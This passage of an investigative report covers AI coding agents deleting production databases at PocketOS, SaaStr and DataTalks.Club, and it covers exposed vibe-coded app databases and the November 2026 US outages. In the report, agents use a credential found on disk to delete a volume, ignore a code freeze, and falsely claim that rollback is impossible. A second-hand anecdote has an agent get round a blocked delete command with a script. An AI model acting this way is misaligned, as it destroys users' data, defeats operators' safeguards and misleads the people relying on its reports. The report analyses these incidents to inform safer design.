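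The evidence for what the agent did is better, because Railway has published the same command and confirmed that the agent found the token on the user's machine. But Crane does not explain how an agent working in staging got the identifier of a volume that held production data. The agent wrote that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. If they did, PocketOS's staging copy was never properly separate from production.

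### What Crane knew, and whom he blames

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He writes that he did not know it could also delete production volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if he had. He also seems not to have known where the backups were. Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Crane thinks the warning was buried.

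He calls the loss a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and says little about PocketOS's own choices. He complains that Cursor advertises protection against destructive commands, yet its agent ignored the rules. He points out that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. He does not say whether PocketOS was using that setting. He thinks Railway's failures are arguably worse, because they affect every customer who keeps production data there. The day before the deletion, Railway had been promoting a service that connects AI agents to its platform.

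Crane had written that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it had unlimited powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's reply, a blog post titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already create tokens that worked only in one workspace, project or environment, and PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

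A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The narrower types restrict where a token works, but apparently not what it can do there. Custom domains normally belong to the live service, so a token for managing them would have needed access to production and could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Crane wanted tokens restricted by operation as well. Abdelwahab mentions such permissions only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf, so Crane overstated his case but was partly right.

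In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another customer, sungkhum, asked whether the company planned to fix these problems. Someone in the thread thought customers would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The next comment was that scoped keys would be nice.

Railway's weakest point was that its website and API handled deletions differently. When a customer deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion. A deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups, and Tom's Hardware read the blog post as an admission of some culpability. Cooper, though, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions. "Granted"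 overstates it, since by Railway's own account the agent found the token on disk.

Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no reply from either. The public argument has therefore been only between the customer and the hosting company. Leib's article also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's editor.

### Jason Lemkin's code freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 vibe coding an application without a developer on Replit, a platform that writes, runs and hosts software from a user's descriptions. The Stack reports that he used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the ninth day he discovered that Replit's agent had deleted the application's database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

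Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. A company with a deployment pipeline can enforce a freeze by making the pipeline reject every change, but Lemkin could only type instructions to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and Tom's Hardware quotes one directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to SaaStr, Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze at the time, so the warnings did not change what the agent was able to do.

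When its database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. It later wrote that it had "panicked", as a person might when apologizing, but this probably explains very little about the software. SaaStr mainly blames the arrangement of the databases. The preview, where Lemkin and the agent tried things out, used the same database as the live application, a possibility that had never occurred to Lemkin. A professional web developer would probably have asked about this on the first day, but Replit sells to people who do not know to ask.

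The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that included database changes, so he could have checked the claim in a few minutes.

SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also that it had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. Language models often answer confidently even without the documentation they need, so the agent could have made the false statement without intending to deceive. Lemkin told Fortune that even if he had known better, "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged the claim about the database. This seems right, since he had little chance of foreseeing the deletion but could well have caught the false claim about recovery.

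The loss may also have been smaller than it sounded. According to The Stack, "production" overstates what was a quick project built to test Replit. The Stack also notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. SaaStr describes the application as still being built, although it calls the records live business data. Replit did accept that its agent had deleted the records, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable".

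Replit started separating development databases from production databases within days of the deletion, and the feature was in beta by 24 July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company also announced better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it was an enforced freeze.

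As of December 2026, Replit states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most applications it can read a copy. The agent's work can still affect production, because when the user publishes a new version, Replit applies any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

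If the agent renames a column from "phone" to "mobile", Replit asks at publication whether this is a rename. Unless the user confirms that it is, publishing deletes the old column and every phone number in it. This risk is far smaller than the one Lemkin faced, but avoiding it still requires a user who understands the question. Some older applications kept a shared database for much longer. Copying an application used to connect the copy to the original's database, and Replit shut down the last of these shared databases only in June 2026.

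### How Terraform's state file misled an expert

Unlike Lemkin, who did not know how his system was set up, Grigorev had set up his own with a tool he teaches. He lost his database because one file changed and he did not notice.

Terraform works from a written description that names each item, but only the state file records which real database in the cloud each name refers to. `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and the cloud, and lists what Terraform would change. `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file.

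For example, a description might specify a single database named `courses`. The live database has the identifier db-1, and a state file on an old computer links the name to that identifier. The owner starts work on a new laptop and forgets to copy the file.

| Stage | State file on the new laptop | Databases in the cloud | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any command | None | db-1 (live) | Nothing |
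| After `terraform apply` | `courses` is db-2 | db-1 (live), db-2 (empty duplicate) | db-2 |
| After the old state file replaces the new one | `courses` is db-1 | db-1 (live), db-2 (empty duplicate) | db-1 |

The missing state file does little harm by itself. Without it, Terraform has no record of the existing database and creates a duplicate. Running `terraform destroy` at that point would remove only the duplicate. Once the old state file replaces the new one, the same command deletes the live database and leaves the duplicate running.

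Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". An auto-approve option skips the wait, and Grigorev mentions a command with this option in his timeline. The list might not have helped much in the small example, because the item is named `courses` in both cases and only the identifier differs. It would probably have helped Grigorev, because he had stopped creating his duplicates partway, and a complete list of the course platform would have been longer than he expected.

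Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault and that he "over-relied on the AI agent to run Terraform commands". He names the tool, Claude Code, but not the model behind it. By delegating planning, applying and destroying to the agent, he removed the last safety layer. He no longer lets the agent run any commands on his infrastructure. It produces a plan, which he reads before typing the commands himself. He has also moved the state file to online storage, so that a new laptop cannot start with an empty record.

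Grigorev told Rootly that his remaining problem is overconfidence in his Terraform skills: "I think I still have that one." His skill may even have made the agent's proposal more convincing, because he knew that Terraform is the right tool for removing what Terraform has created.

### Backups that disappear with the data

Backups protect against a deletion only if the deletion cannot also erase them. Crane's were in the volume that the agent deleted, and AWS removed Grigorev's automatic backups together with his database. Both men's regular backups would have helped them recover from a corrupted table or a bad update, but not from the loss of the whole database.

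In both cases the hosting company had another copy that the customer could not see. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane and Grigorev had wrongly believed that their backups were safe, and they later feared, also wrongly, that the data was gone. Grigorev had already begun to plan for a permanent loss. He thought he could rescue the course in progress, but he would have lost the older ones. One table of homework answers had 1,943,200 rows.

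Customers cannot count on their provider having a hidden copy of deleted data. A later Railway customer, docrocket-mad, deleted the tables inside a live database but left the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer cited Railway's blog post about PocketOS and asked Railway's engineers to look for a copy. Others in the thread answered that the safeguards in the PocketOS case did not apply, and that Railway could do nothing for a customer who had not made or enabled backups. The 48-hour delay protects the volume but not data deleted inside it.

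Railway now documents point-in-time recovery, a kind of backup that covers such deletions. It sends the database's running log of changes to separate storage, and the customer can restore the database to any moment in the log, including the minute before a mistake. But the customer has to switch it on beforehand, which requires knowing that the ordinary backups are not enough.

Grigorev now tests his backups every night. A program restores the latest one to a new database, counts the rows in one table to make sure it works, and then stops the copy to save money. He also exports the data to files that neither the database nor Terraform controls. The nightly test shows that he can restore a backup, but such a test would not have warned him or Crane that deleting the original database would delete the backup too. They would have had to read the hosting company's documentation to learn that,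 or delete a practice database and see what was left.

### Instructions in a prompt and enforced permissions

All three operators had set limits for their agents through instructions. Lemkin typed eleven warnings. Grigorev told Rootly that he had instructed Claude Code not to touch production, to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first. PocketOS had written safety rules for its project, and Cursor adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, to the user's request.

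An instruction in a prompt makes some actions less likely but cannot block them, because the model still determines how the instruction applies in each case. A cloud system that enforces permissions blocks a forbidden command regardless of the model's reasoning. Crane, who had relied on written rules, concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

The instructions failed in different ways. After deleting the volume, the PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what the agent did. Any engineer would still see that the rule was meant for cases like this one, and the agent wrote as much. Grigorev's instruction was sound when he gave it, but he unknowingly overrode it when he agreed to the destroy command. Lemkin's case looks most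 like plain disregard of an order, although it is hard to be sure without his full prompts.

Blocking particular commands is stricter than instructing an agent in a prompt, but the agent may find another way to do the same thing. Grigorev told Rootly about a Twitter post in which someone had blocked the standard delete command for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Codex wrote a short Python program that deleted the files instead. The anecdote is second-hand, but the PocketOS deletion makes it plausible. There, the agent sent the deletion as an ordinary web request, using a program that developers constantly use for harmless purposes, so a filter for dangerous command names could easily have missed it.

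Grigorev says an agent should have no way to reach production, but he does not fully follow this himself. He has split his projects into separate Terraform setups but kept them in one AWS account. He accepts the risk because he does not want the extra work for a one-person business.

Permissions can also fail if nobody knows which ones the agent has. PocketOS apparently never gave its agent a token for deleting volumes, but it left one where the agent could read it. Least privilege therefore has to cover every credential the agent can reach, including old ones in forgotten files. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's new connection service for agents, which leaves no token on disk and offers a fixed set of tools, and says that an agent cannot go rogue there. That may be true of what an agent does through the service, but the agent could still find an old token and use it to bypass the service.

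### The agents' errors and the operators' understanding

| | SaaStr, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Not named (the tool was Claude Code) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| The agent's error | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Swapped the state file, then proposed `destroy` | Guessed that the deletion would affect only staging |
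| What let the error reach live data | One database for the preview and the live application | One state file for test and live systems, and no permission prompts | A token that worked across the whole account |
| What made the loss look permanent | A false answer about rollback | Backups deleted with the database | Immediate deletion, with backups in the same volume |

Anthropic has since replaced these models, but agents still delete files by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a newer model that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Newer models may well make such mistakes less often per task, but people also give them more tasks, and a handful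 of news stories is not enough to show which effect is larger.

Better safeguards would have limited the damage from each of the three errors, whichever model was used. Lemkin would have lost only some test data if development and production had used separate databases. AWS would have refused to delete Grigorev's database if he had switched on deletion protection, as he has since done. Crane could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon if the API had delayed deletions for as long as the website did.

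The use of agents may still have mattered. Like the overly broad role in Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, PocketOS's token had apparently done no harm until an agent used it. A developer fixing a login problem in staging would be very unlikely to search unrelated files for a credential and then use it to delete a disk, so this loss seems the least likely of the three to have happened without AI. Lemkin's loss is harder to judge. People have wiped live databases by hand when test and live data were in the same place, but without AI he would probably not have been building the application at all.

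Grigorev understood his system best and had a chance to check. Crane had no such chance, because the deletion took nine seconds and nobody asked him to approve it. A competent colleague could have helped only beforehand, by asking what the token could do or where Railway kept the backups. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Gaps in knowledge like his cause no trouble until something else goes wrong. Lemkin knew the least about what he was running and relied on the agent even for facts about Replit.

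Grigorev's expertise did not prevent the deletion, but it helped him afterwards. He searched the AWS event log, found that a backup had been made at 2 a.m. that day, and paid for faster support to ask about it. While AWS looked for the backup, he rebuilt the rest of the platform. Lemkin asked the agent whether the data was recoverable. According to SaaStr, he nearly lost records because of its answer, but he was able to restore them.

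## Apps published without working access rules

Crane and Lemkin knew something was wrong because their data had disappeared, but an app that shows its users' records to strangers seems to work normally. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found thousands of such apps, many of them vibe-coded.

### The browser and the database

In an older design for web applications, the browser sends every request to a server that the developer controls. Code on that server works out who is asking, fetches the right data and sends back only that. Visitors cannot change this code or get around it to reach the database.

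Many AI-built apps have no such server. They keep their data with a hosting company such as Supabase, and the browser queries the database directly. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* that Supabase is popular with vibe coders because it is easy to set up.

The browser needs a key to reach the database, so the key is in the web page's code, where any visitor can find it. Supabase intends this key to be public. Nagli compares it to a project identifier. It identifies the database to connect to and is no evidence that the person using it can be trusted.

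The protection has to come from row-level security, which is a set of database rules that determine which rows each person may read or change. The database applies these rules to every request, including those made outside the app. If the rules are missing or too loose, nothing else stops a stranger from reading or changing the data. Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a tool that looks for such gaps, warns that any visitor could exploit them.

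### One table under three rules

Suppose Ben has used an AI tool to build an app for his sports club. The app's `users` table has one row for each member, with their name, email address, phone number and the ID assigned at registration. Ben signs in and opens his profile page, which requests his row from the database.

| Rule for reading the table | Ben's profile page | A visitor with no account can get | A stranger who registers can get |
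|---|---|---|---|
| None (row-level security is off) | Shows Ben's details | Every row | Every row |
| Anyone who has signed in may read it | Shows Ben's details | Nothing | Every row |
| A member may read only the row with their own ID | Shows Ben's details | Nothing | Their own row |

Without a rule, anyone can get the club's whole membership list. The second rule shuts out visitors without an account, but if anyone may register, a stranger needs only an email address to see the whole list. The third releases a row only if the ID in it matches the ID of the person asking. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* recommends a rule of this form.

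Ben's test passes in all three cases because his profile page requests only his own row, and the rules differ only in how the database handles requests that the app does not make. Signing in as a second member would not reveal the difference, since the page would then request only that member's row. Ben would have to read the rules or check what the database itself returns to someone who should get nothing.

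A maker who tests his app by looking at it would notice an access rule that was too strict. If he switched on row-level security and wrote no rules, the database would return nothing and his profile page would be blank. That mistake is harmless, but he would then probably ask the AI tool to fix the page, and the easiest fix is a dangerous rule that lets everyone in.

Adding, changing and deleting rows each need rules as well. A club's app that stops strangers from reading members' phone numbers may still let them replace those numbers.

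### Lovable's showcase

Lovable builds web apps from users' descriptions and often stores the apps' data in Supabase. On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found that he could get the email addresses of about 500 users of Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable denied on X that there was a problem, then deleted its posts and the site. Linkable later came back with a two-dollar fee.

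Palmer at first thought the fault was the visible key, but it was the missing access rules. His mistake suggests that the design is easy to misread, even for someone who works in the industry. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked for the same fault in 1,645 projects from Launched, Lovable's showcase for its customers' work. They found inadequate row-level security in 170 of the projects (10.3%), at 303 addresses from which the apps fetched data. The exposed information included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. A stranger could use the keys to run up bills for the app's owner. The researchers had been able to obtain the list of projects because the showcase also lacked working rules.

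The 10.3% figure could be too low for Lovable apps in general, because the researchers' program visited only home pages and did not sign in, and Palmer presumed that projects in a showcase would be more polished than most. It could also be too high, because the program could detect that a table was readable but not whether its maker meant it to be public, as with a list of products for sale. Palmer and Low worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, though they disclosed this in their first email to Lovable.

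Lovable confirmed on 24 March that it had received the email but, Palmer writes, never answered it. On 14 April, an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same weakness, used it to extract people's debts and home addresses, and posted about it. Ten days later, Lovable released a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a table had a rule. In the sports club example, such a scan would report the missing rule but pass the rule that lets every registered user read the whole table.

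Palmer tested Linkable again in May. Its rules now seemed to work for people who had signed in, but not for anyone else. A visitor without an account could still read everything and could also add records, and the researchers added one that marked them as having paid. On 29 May they published the weakness as CVE-2025-48757. A shorter notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), describes the flaw as rules that do not match the app's business logic. That description includes rules that exist but are wrong, which the scan could not detect.

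### Whether the platform or the maker is responsible

The US government's vulnerability database lists the CVE as disputed. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. The company kept to this position in 2026, when the newspaper Handelsblatt asked it about a much larger set of exposed apps. Lovable called the problem industry-wide, and it tells users in its documentation to make sure that their apps are secure enough for their purpose.

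Lovable has a point about what the rules should say. A club must decide whether its members may see one another's phone numbers, and no platform can determine that from the table alone. Pluto Security also tells users of AI builders that they are responsible for what they build.

The argument is weaker for apps with no rule at all. A platform can keep a club's tables closed until somebody opens them without knowing anything about the club. Palmer's main complaint was that Lovable left this step to people who did not know it existed, and he asked the company to make the secure setting the default. He also describes Linkable as maintained by a Lovable employee, and if the company's staff could get the rules wrong twice on one small site, its customers were unlikely to get them right.

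This kind of flaw does not fit a CVE entry well. Normally the supplier releases a patch and customers install it. Here each published app had its own database with its own rules, so improving Lovable's generator would not by itself fix the apps already online. Someone had to correct each one, and Palmer says Lovable did not notify the affected users.

The platform is responsible for flaws in its own systems. SQ Magazine's *Lovable API flaw exposes user project data* describes a flaw, reportedly disclosed to Lovable in March 2026, that left older projects exposed for weeks. Customers could not have prevented this by writing better access rules.

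### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, became famous within days at the end of January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code," and said that AI had turned an idea for the architecture into reality. Researchers at Wiz looked at the site on 31 January and found within minutes that its production database had no row-level security, so anyone could use the site's public key to read and change all the data.

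Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations among the exposed data. Each token served as an agent's password, so anyone who had it could post as that agent. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, so the token count is a poor measure of how many people were affected. Most of the email addresses seem to have come from a sign-up list for a product Moltbook had not yet launched. That list held 29,631 addresses, which may be why Infosecurity Magazine gives a total of 30,000.

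Some users had shared keys to their OpenAI accounts in private messages, so Moltbook's mistake exposed those accounts too. Outsiders could also edit any post. Since thousands of agents read the posts, an attacker could have planted text that the agents might have followed as instructions, a method called prompt injection.

The repair took less than three hours, but in four rounds:

1. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and at 23:29 Moltbook's team closed three tables, including those with the tokens and the owners' details.
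2. At 00:13 the team closed four more, one of which held the private messages.
3. At 00:31 Wiz noticed that outsiders could still edit posts. The team blocked this 13 minutes later.
4. At 00:50 Wiz found further open tables, including the sign-up list, and by 01:00 the team had closed them all.

Wiz had changed a post to prove that it could. The third fix locked the researchers out before they could change it back, so Moltbook had to delete the text.

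Wiz traces the whole exposure to "a single Supabase configuration setting". That describes the cause fairly but makes the repair sound simpler than it was. The team had to protect each table, and blocking reads did not necessarily block changes. Still, the speed of the repair suggests that the rules were easy enough to write once somebody pointed out the need for them. A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same gap independently, so it was not hard to find for people who knew where to look.

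The founder said AI wrote the code, so there is little doubt that it contributed to the failure. Anyone familiar with Supabase would have checked row-level security before launch and caught the problem. The founder seems to have lacked knowledge more than diligence, but asking someone who knew Supabase for an hour of their time would have been a modest precaution for a site with more than a million accounts.

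### Larger scans in 2026

Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, worked with Handelsblatt to scan apps built with Lovable. According to *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that stored data in Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and in 7,403 the records contained email addresses.

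Some of the 71% of apps may well have shown only data that was meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu, so not all of them necessarily leaked. The 7,403 apps that exposed email addresses, about a fifth of those examined, are a better guide, but Crissy Field, which sells security reviews, warns that some of the addresses were public contacts or test data. It also says that its sample does not represent all Lovable apps. Some of the exposures were serious. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages, and other exposed records included over 1,000 with passport numbers.

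UpGuard, another security company, searched more widely in September. It started from about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables that outsiders could read. More than half contained personal data, according to Loupia (2026) in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, explains that UpGuard mostly judged this from the names of tables and columns, without downloading the contents.

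UpGuard looked more closely at a few databases and found clearer evidence of exposure. A service for creators of adult content exposed data on 65,467 users, including dates of birth, details from identity documents and more than 100,000 private messages. A company that helps people move to Canada had 884 customers' passwords in readable form. A database linked to an African country's consular service revealed addresses, some of them temporary, for 25,000 people. But UpGuard's count covers Supabase databases in general, including some presumably set up without AI, so it does not measure how often AI-built apps fail.

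Some apps are open simply because their makers published them to everyone. The security firm Claroc checked 37,571 apps made with Grok Build, an AI app builder, and 94.7% opened without a login. Cornelißen (2026), in *Grok Build*, reports that most were harmless, such as games and calculators, but about one in ten contained internal or personal data. When Claroc published an app from its paid account, the tool had preselected "Anyone with the link". One open app was a briefing from an intensive care unit with a patient's laboratory results. Another 24 came from employees of X and of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, the company behind Grok.

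An employee could have quickly found this problem by opening the link in a browser without signing in and seeing the page appear. Ben could not have checked his membership table that way.

Red Access, an Israeli security company, found a similar problem in May among apps from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Some of these tools also made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Published accounts of the company's figures differ somewhat. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports 380,000 public items, of which about 5,000, or about 1%, contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which draws on WIRED, reports that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no access controls and that close to 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data.

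The headline rates vary so much mainly because the companies counted different things. The 98% in Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), for example, includes apps with any finding, and about half of the findings were low severity or informational. Only 173 apps, or 16%, had a critical flaw.

| Scan | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
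|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | Inadequate row-level security | 10.3% |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 AI-built apps that use Supabase | At least one critical flaw | 16% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | Databases with readable tables | 16,326 |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable apps that use Supabase | Email addresses in records sent without a login | 21% |
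| Claroc, November 2026 | 37,571 Grok Build apps | Apps that opened without a login | 94.7% |

The table does not show whether AI-built apps became safer or more dangerous between 2025 and 2026. The figure for Lovable was a tenth in the earlier scan and a fifth in the later one, but the samples have little in common, and many of the email addresses may have been harmless. The scans do show that the problem persisted for more than a year after the publicity of 2025.

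### The same mistake before vibe coding

Developers published apps without working access rules before AI tools built many apps. Google's Firebase lets browsers and phones connect directly to a hosted database and relies on security rules to protect the data. Willison (2024), in *18th March 2024*, describes a scan that found over 124 million unprotected records across about 900 applications, including 20 million passwords. Only 24% of the site owners the researchers contacted fixed the problem.

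The design is therefore hazardous for any developer, and it is hard to say whether a particular open database would have been closed without AI. None of these scans compared AI-built apps with similar apps that people wrote themselves. AI has probably still increased the number of open databases, because it lets people publish apps they could not have built before, and these people are the least likely to have heard of row-level security. A coding agent can create the tables, connect them to the app and get everything working without restricting who can read them.

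Defaults can help people who do not know what to ask for, but only if the defaults also apply to the tools they use. Antipov reports that tables created by hand in Supabase's dashboard get row-level security automatically, but that AI agents and other outside tools may create tables in ways that bypass this protection. The people who most rely on the default may therefore not get it. The gap is significant because agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases (Knight, 2026, *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*).

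On 30 May 2026, Supabase began to introduce a stricter default for new projects. The browser can no longer reach a new table, however it was created, until someone grants access. Supabase planned to extend this default to existing projects on 30 October, but existing tables keep their old permissions. Their owners have to check those permissions, and many presumably do not know that they should.

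Cornelißen advises owners of Lovable apps to check the Security Advisor in Supabase's dashboard, which lists open tables, and then to test the app with an account that should have no rights. Lovable now runs a quick scan whenever a user publishes an app. A more thorough scan runs only if the user asks for it, and Lovable says neither scan can guarantee security.

### Exposed data and stolen data

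As at Meta, data can be exposed without anyone with bad intentions reading it. For these apps, there is almost no public evidence of whether anyone did.

Palmer's disclosure to Lovable said that the flaw was being exploited, but cited the Palantir engineer's post as evidence. That engineer did extract strangers' personal data, apparently to demonstrate the problem. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability catalogue, includes a June 2025 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded a proof of concept but no attacks. At Moltbook, Wiz read some of the data, says it has deleted everything it accessed, and reports no sign that criminals had accessed the data first. Handelsblatt likewise warned only that thieves could have used the gaps in Lovable apps for at least a year.

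The reports on these apps do not document anyone losing money or coming to other harm. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*, a thinly sourced summary of one researcher's claims, describes a Lovable-built education app with more than 18,000 users in which outsiders could have deleted accounts and altered grades. It gives no instance of anyone doing so.

The lack of proven theft is only weak evidence that nobody took the data. A stranger who copies an open table uses the same public key as the app, so the copying may look like ordinary traffic, and an owner who believes the data is private has no reason to search the logs. Security companies found these databases with automated scans, which criminals can also run without publishing the results. Somebody has probably copied data from at least a few of the thousands of open databases.

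An operator may have to report an exposure even without proof that data was stolen. Cornelißen points out that openly accessible personal data may count as a reportable breach under European data protection law, which gives the operator 72 hours to report it after learning of the exposure. Many makers of such apps will first learn of it when a researcher writes to them.

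## The US outages of November 2026

In 2026, AI tools were finding security flaws in the software of large banks and government agencies faster than staff could safely fix them. When outages hit email, flights, online banking and a spy agency's network within about a week in November, several well-placed people blamed the outages on rushed fixes to flaws that AI had found.

If this explanation is true, the AI tools were right about the flaws, and the damage came from people who changed old systems without being able to foresee the effects. That would be an unusual kind of AI failure, and whether it counts as incompetent use would depend on what those people relied on. The explanation is probably wrong for the email and flight outages.

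### Five failures and the causes given

*Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (Gatz, 2026) collected the first explanations, and some of the organizations have since given fuller ones.

| Began | What failed | Cause given | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Apple's iCloud mail, photos and sign-in, for some hours | None | Apple has not disclosed one |
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams, for about a day | A defect in a July update | Microsoft |
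| 13 November | Airline departures across the US, for almost five hours | A new router on a flawed fibre-optic line | The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| 16 November | Online banking at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | JPMorgan Chase |
| 17 November | The internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), for three days | Patches to the programming language PHP | Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence |

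Apple's outage is the hardest to assess, and even its date is uncertain. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a failure of iCloud and Apple Pay among the events that followed 12 November, so Apple may have had two outages.

Customers of Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Capital One and other banks also reported trouble on 16 November. Some of those banks may have had no failure of their own, because a bottleneck at one bank can delay transactions at the banks it deals with (KIRO 7, *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase ripples across U.S. banking industry*, 2026). According to Gatz, nobody has established which of them had separate failures.

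### Microsoft's July update

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Microsoft's preliminary incident report, which describes a defect that had no noticeable effect for more than three months. In July the company updated its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. The update caused lock contention, in which too many parts of a program wait at once for something they share. This could use up a server's processor and memory.

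Lock contention gets worse on machines with more processor cores, because more work is going on at the same time. Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores, and it passed. The update then ran worldwide without trouble until two other things happened together:

1. Teams switched its traffic to the gateway that also carries Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
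2. An unrelated problem from the day before had already taken nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity out of service.

When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours the failure had spread to over 80% of the servers. Restarted servers collapsed again under the waiting traffic, much as AWS's server management system had collapsed under its backlog in October 2025. Rolling back was little help because the faulty change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

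An engineer who knew which machines the gateway ran on could have asked for a load test on them. This is an ordinary request, but after three quiet months few people would have thought to make it.

Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to Gatz. The software architect Chris Woodruff reports that the company also ruled out the involvement of AI agents. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, argues that unreviewed AI code will cause outages like this one, but concedes that nobody can trace any of the November outages to AI-written code. This concession deserves some weight because it goes against his argument. His assumption that people wrote all the failed software "the old way" goes a little beyond the evidence, since Microsoft did not say in either statement how its engineers produced the July update.

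Rushed patching is also an unlikely cause, because Microsoft had load-tested the update and run it for a whole season before the outages.

### The router in Arkansas

The halt of flights has the best-documented cause of the five, because officials had to explain it to Congress. The FAA's contractor L3Harris was replacing old copper telephone lines with fibre-optic cable across the air traffic control network. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the testimony that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave on 1 December:

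1. On 21 October, technicians tried to install a new router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. They came back on 13 November. The router was still hard to configure, because the fibre-optic line had a flaw.
3. They installed it anyway. In Bedford's words, the technician "ultimately forced it through".
4. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which spread through the network and disrupted radar and radio at 17 control centres.

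The flood was roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The network stabilized only when L3Harris blocked the Arkansas site and a second one in Texas. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the halt did not directly cause all of them.

The companies involved describe the fault differently. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says the recent switch from copper to fibre made worse. The manufacturer of the new router had earlier said that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". These accounts may all be partly true, since a poor line, mismatched equipment and a forced installation could easily combine. None of them involves an AI tool or a security patch. In September a congressman had objected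 to an AI-assisted traffic tool at Washington-area airports, but Gatz found nothing in the public record connecting the tool to the outage.

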